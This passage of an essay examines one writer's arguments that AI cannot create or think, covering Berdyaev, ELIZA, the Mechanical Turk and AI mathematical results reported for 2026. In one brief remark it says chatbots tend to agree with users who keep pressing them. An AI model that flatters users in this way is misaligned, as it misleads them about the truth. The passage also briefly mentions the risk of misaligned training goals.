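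McDiarmid could fairly cite this against anyone who says AI can already replace a skilled researcher. It gives his claim about the bridge much less support. Most people would also fall short of the standard Epoch sets for its specialists, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A narrow system such as AlphaFold could not have attempted the graphics or the articles. The test also covers only one employer's work, so it provides little evidence about nursing or plumbing.

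Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, takes a position between these results. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so the gap is larger by McDiarmid's broader standard. Even so, "almost" is hard to reconcile with McDiarmid's statement that researchers were not even on the right road.

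McDiarmid could still be right about the singularity as he defined it, since a machine might surpass people at every task without ruling them, let alone the universe. But he told his readers to rest easy because such a machine could not exist, which was poor reassurance by the end of 2026, and he gave them no separate reason to think it would leave them in charge.

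## Writing on AI and human creativity, 2024 to 2026

McDiarmid seems to have written little about AI in 2024 and 2025, and his main work on it was a two-part interview with William Dembski in July 2025 about how chatbots describe intelligent design. The programme notes to the first part, Intelligent Design the Future's *Can AI Accurately Portray Intelligent Design?* (2025), raise the question of whether language models can rise above the "biases of sources like Wikipedia" and help the theory get a fairer hearing. In the second part, Intelligent Design the Future's *Bill Dembski* (2025), Dembski, who had been testing models on the subject for some time, warned that they sometimes invent things and advised listeners to check their answers independently.

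That is sound advice, and it also applies to answers the user likes. Chatbots often come to agree with a user who keeps pressing, so their agreement with a design theorist is little evidence that the theorist is right. A chatbot answer that calls intelligent design unscientific matches the view of most scientists, which is a bias only if they are wrong.

McDiarmid returned to writing about AI with a column in the Chicago Tribune, published on 31 January 2026 according to Mind Matters' *McDiarmid* (2026). The column contains his fullest argument about what AI cannot do.

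### The Chicago Tribune column

In *AI can't function without our creativity* (2026), McDiarmid grants that AI's output is "remarkable" and looks creative, but he says the creativity comes from the people who supply the training data, programming and prompts. He therefore considers AI "an impressive way to interact with ourselves" that can't create anything.

McDiarmid bases his argument that AI cannot create on the work of Nikolai Berdyaev (1874–1948), a Russian Christian philosopher. According to Trimble, in *Reading Nikolai Berdyaev's 'Man and Machine'* (2023), Berdyaev began as a Marxist but later decided that Marxism could not answer the main questions about human nature. In *The Meaning of the Creative Act* (1916), Berdyaev held that to create is to bring forth something that wasn't there before, and that only a free person can do it. He called what lies outside this inner freedom the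 world of necessity, where "nothing is created" and things only pass from one state to another. McDiarmid puts AI in that world because its code, data and prompts fix what it does, so it lacks the freedom needed to create.

To show that people can, he draws on the Bible without naming it. He mentions the naming of the animals, which comes from Genesis, and the apostle Paul's description of people as a living masterpiece capable of good works.

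McDiarmid then recommends creating something every day, such as a painting, a letter to a friend or a few words of encouragement. He also advises readers to use AI less and "be boss over it". Before opening a chatbot, he says, people should ask how it will affect their creativity, whether they could get help another way, and what mental and even spiritual toll the session will take. Finally, he asks readers to consider where their creativity comes from. He says that scientists have found "bountiful evidence of complexity and engineering in living systems", which he thinks unaided evolution is very unlikely to have produced, but he doesn't say what the evidence is.

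McDiarmid's examples of daily creativity conflict with his definition. He quotes Berdyaev's statement that creation is "out of nothing" and differs from rearranging what already exists. Two sentences later he offers "a reorganized room in your house" as an example, but reorganizing a room is rearranging what already exists. He is right that this can be creative, but then AI can't be disqualified just because it rearranges existing material.

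### How a language model writes

McDiarmid also writes that AI analyses a request "letter by letter, using conditional if-then protocols" and statistical prediction. The language models behind ChatGPT and the other chatbots he names do use statistical prediction, but they do not work letter by letter or follow if-then protocols.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. "Unhappiness" might become "un" and "happiness". Earlier models often miscounted the letters in a word because they didn't receive the letters one by one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and combines the lists using billions of other numbers, called weights, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. After "The fiddler tuned her", "fiddle" might get 60% and "strings" 15%. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation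 for the next token.

During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely next time. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers and solve problems. Programmers don't choose the weights themselves or write rules for what the model should say about a subject such as fiddles.

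If-then rules are a fair description of a much older program, ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. McDiarmid correctly explains in *Why We Keep Falling for Thinking Machines* (2026) that ELIZA looked for keywords and filled in scripted replies. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. He says modern chatbots are far more sophisticated, and this time he doesn't mention if-then rules. He does repeat that chatbots study questions letter by letter.

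The mistake doesn't refute his main argument. Berdyaev would presumably have assigned a calculation with learned weights to the world of necessity too. Models usually select their tokens partly at random, but randomness isn't freedom either. The mistake matters because a reader who imagines a list of rules will assume that a programmer anticipated everything the machine can produce.

### Two results in mathematics

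Two mathematical discoveries of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that picture. One concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles adds a fifth, across the short diagonal. For large numbers of points, Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a carefully chosen grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

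The other discovery concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The 1939 Jacobian conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, a second map of the same kind can always undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

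Nobody had found either answer before, so neither was in the training data. People did pose both problems, build the models and write the mathematics the models learned from, as McDiarmid could point out. But a doctoral student also learns from other people's work and often solves a problem that a supervisor chose, and still gets credit for the proof.

The two results refute his phrase "merely rearranged" if it means that AI produces nothing new. The phrase could also mean that AI combines existing materials, which is as true of *Hamlet* as it is of the Jacobian counterexample, a new arrangement of familiar algebraic symbols.

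The mathematician Ada Lovelace made a more precise version of McDiarmid's objection in her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's design for the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer. She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything." Her description suited a machine that followed instructions step by step. But nobody knew how to order a computer to produce the Jacobian counterexample, because most of the work was finding it.

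McDiarmid could still reply, following Berdyaev, that freedom makes an act creative, not novelty. On this view, a machine could prove a hundred new theorems without creating anything, while a child who freely draws a lopsided horse has created something. This position is consistent, and no mathematical result could refute it.

But it makes his conclusion much less informative. If AI cannot create simply because it lacks freedom, then saying so gives no indication of what it can produce. An illustrator might be reassured to read that machines lack true creativity and still lose work to one, because her clients pay for pictures, whether or not the maker was free. McDiarmid would also have to show that people have the kind of freedom he means, but he quotes Berdyaev and gives no argument of his own. The objection to Jay Richards's argument about choice applies here too, since a choice may be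 free and still be wholly physical.

McDiarmid also can't argue that AI isn't creative because people made it. He believes that God made people and gave them their creativity, yet he still counts what they create as their own work, so having a maker doesn't rule out creating. He would need to add that God can give a creature freedom and engineers can't, which again assumes the point in dispute.

This may explain why a column about chatbots ends with biology. If natural selection, which has no freedom or imagination, produced wings and eyes, then the world of necessity can produce much that is new. McDiarmid's argument is safer if living things were designed. Few biologists accept that they were, so the ending is likely to persuade only readers who already agree with him about evolution.

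### The Human Adventure

McDiarmid develops these ideas in his Substack newsletter, *The Human Adventure*. Its launch date is unclear, but it was running by 17 April 2026. He probably started it after the Tribune column, since his biography in the welcome post already lists the Chicago Tribune among his outlets. He opens that post by telling readers they are losing their freedom. He wants to help them recover it, along with their creativity and relationships, and he again starts from Jacques Ellul's warning about the pursuit of efficiency. He promises paying subscribers three or four posts a month, including poems and recordings, and free subscribers one.

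The early posts are mainly about AI. McDiarmid wrote again about Berdyaev's world of necessity on 24 April, and a week later listed the drawbacks of AI's convenience as "Diminished agency. Atrophied creativity. Distorted relationships." In May he began a short history of thinking machines, to explain what AI is before advising readers how to limit it.

McDiarmid's *The Machine That Pretended to Think* (2026) starts with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure that the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in 1770. Kempelen opened the cabinet doors to display the machinery, wound it up with a large key, and invited someone to play. The Turk nearly always won. A chess player was hiding inside on a sliding seat. He followed the game with magnets, copied it on a small board, and moved the Turk's arm with levers. McDiarmid thinks AI is similar, except that it conceals "human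 civilization itself", the work of millions of people compressed into statistical patterns.

The comparison works well for the people whom users never see. They include the writers of the training data and workers paid to rate a model's answers, and Amazon named its marketplace for small online jobs Mechanical Turk. But the comparison is a poor description of who chooses the moves. The Turk could not move a pawn without the man in the cabinet, and it played only as well as he did. Modern chess programs beat every human player, including the people who wrote them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games.

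A week later McDiarmid interrupted the history to write about Richard Dawkins. The biologist had spent about three days talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which he nicknamed "Claudia", and came away open to the possibility that AI is conscious. McDiarmid compares him to Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched Weizenbaum work on ELIZA for months, but after a few sessions with it she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". (McDiarmid cites a paper of 1966 for this remark, but it comes from Weizenbaum's 1976 book.)

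The comparison with ELIZA is one of McDiarmid's better arguments. If people felt that ELIZA understood them, then Dawkins's similar feeling about Claude is weak evidence that Claude is conscious. It doesn't follow that Claude isn't conscious, because people's mistake about ELIZA isn't evidence about Claude.

To close that gap, McDiarmid says that "a simulation is not the real thing". That holds for a simulated storm, which produces no rain, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers has really added them. McDiarmid lists both intelligence and consciousness among the things that AI only simulates. Intelligence seems closer to arithmetic, since the disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a real disproof whatever produced it. Consciousness may be more like the storm, but philosophers still disagree about that.

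### Machines and their makers

On 11 June 2026 McDiarmid told subscribers about his Wall Street Journal piece reminding readers of "the unique challenges posed by AI". It is unclear whether this was an opinion column or a letter to the editor. He titled the newsletter post "AI is Not Just Another Tool", which goes further than his cautious remarks about neutrality in 2022 and sets him apart from some of his colleagues. "AI is a Tool, Not a Solution for Everything", published by Mind Matters in 2023, praised Robert Marks for a "neutral, balanced attitude" to AI.

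He gave his reasons for rejecting neutrality two weeks later, in an essay on Berdyaev's "Man and Machine". Berdyaev had published "Man and Machine" in May 1933 in *Put'*, the journal he edited in exile. McDiarmid read it in Trimble's translation after a friend sent it to him. *Artificial Intelligence?* (Oxford University Press, 2024) had already connected it with AI by opening with a quotation from it.

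McDiarmid's *Technology* (2026) sets out Berdyaev's distinction between the organic and the organised. An organism is born and grows as a whole, while people assemble an organisation for a purpose. Technology belongs to the second kind, and Berdyaev thought it draws people into its own way of working. McDiarmid's example is the clock, which lets people coordinate their day and then starts to govern it. He points out that phones display one on the home screen.

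Berdyaev nevertheless wrote, "It is not the machine, but the human which is guilty", and McDiarmid agrees. A machine can be blameless without being neutral. A motorway through a village, for example, changes how everyone there lives, but the planners are to blame if the route is bad. So McDiarmid asks what Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk want to do with their power. He also quotes Berdyaev's fear that a small group with the secrets of technology could "hold hostage the whole of humankind".

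His remedies don't match this diagnosis. He recommends time for contemplation, a slower pace of life and the courage to refuse some uses of technology. These may well help the person who tries them, but they put no pressure on Altman or Musk. If the danger is that a few people hold too much power, somebody has to limit that power, and McDiarmid doesn't say who.

Trimble is more critical of Berdyaev's essay than McDiarmid is. He calls it a work of popular philosophy, written in some haste, and says it falls far short of anticipating the digital age. Berdyaev thought that technology, unlike art, creates a reality "devoid of any symbolism", which is a poor description of computers. McDiarmid mentions none of this, but Trimble does support McDiarmid's hopeful reading of the essay. The German writer Oswald Spengler, whose book on technology probably prompted the essay, thought machines would inevitably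 destroy the civilisation that built them, whereas Berdyaev thought people could still change course.

Trimble also draws a friendlier conclusion about AI from the essay than McDiarmid does. He suggests treating intelligent machines as partners in reaching goals beyond humanity itself, and says people know "just about everything about AI" and have "utter control" over its future. Those last two claims are too confident, and McDiarmid's wariness is easier to defend, because nobody chose a model's weights and researchers can explain only a little of what the weights do.

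### Dependence and public policy

McDiarmid's practical advice is mostly about avoiding dependence on AI. In his post on chatbots, he tells readers to keep their use "limited and advisory", to avoid giving a chatbot a name or addressing it as "you", and to switch off AI features where they can. He also tells them not to let AI do what they can or should do for themselves. On 22 May he published "AI, Education, and the Collapse of Thinking", a post with a veteran teacher's reflections.

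The rule about doing one's own work is the most useful of these. A pupil who asks AI for ten practice questions on fractions still has to solve them, while one who asks for the answers doesn't. McDiarmid's broader advice to depend on AI less applies equally to both pupils, although only the second has let AI do the thinking. One of his main worries is that using AI weakens people's creativity, but he cites no research showing this in the post on chatbots or the Tribune column.

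He does not seem to have taken a public position on how governments should regulate AI, although he has supported age limits for social media and welcomed calls to regulate the largest technology companies. He has also said little about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His question about what Altman and Musk want concerns the developers' own goals. A system could still go wrong under a well-meaning developer if training gave it a different aim, and Berdyaev's rule that the machine is never to blame does not help prevent that.

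The closest McDiarmid has come to addressing human extinction is his denial that a singularity will happen, which Mind Matters reprinted in 2023. In the June 2026 essay, he quotes Berdyaev on a future of perfect machines with "no humans at their helm" and on the "extermination of the person". But he takes these as warnings that people will lose their human character, and he advises readers to slow down and think. He also wrote an undated piece for the Daily Wire called "Skynet Goes Live", after the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.
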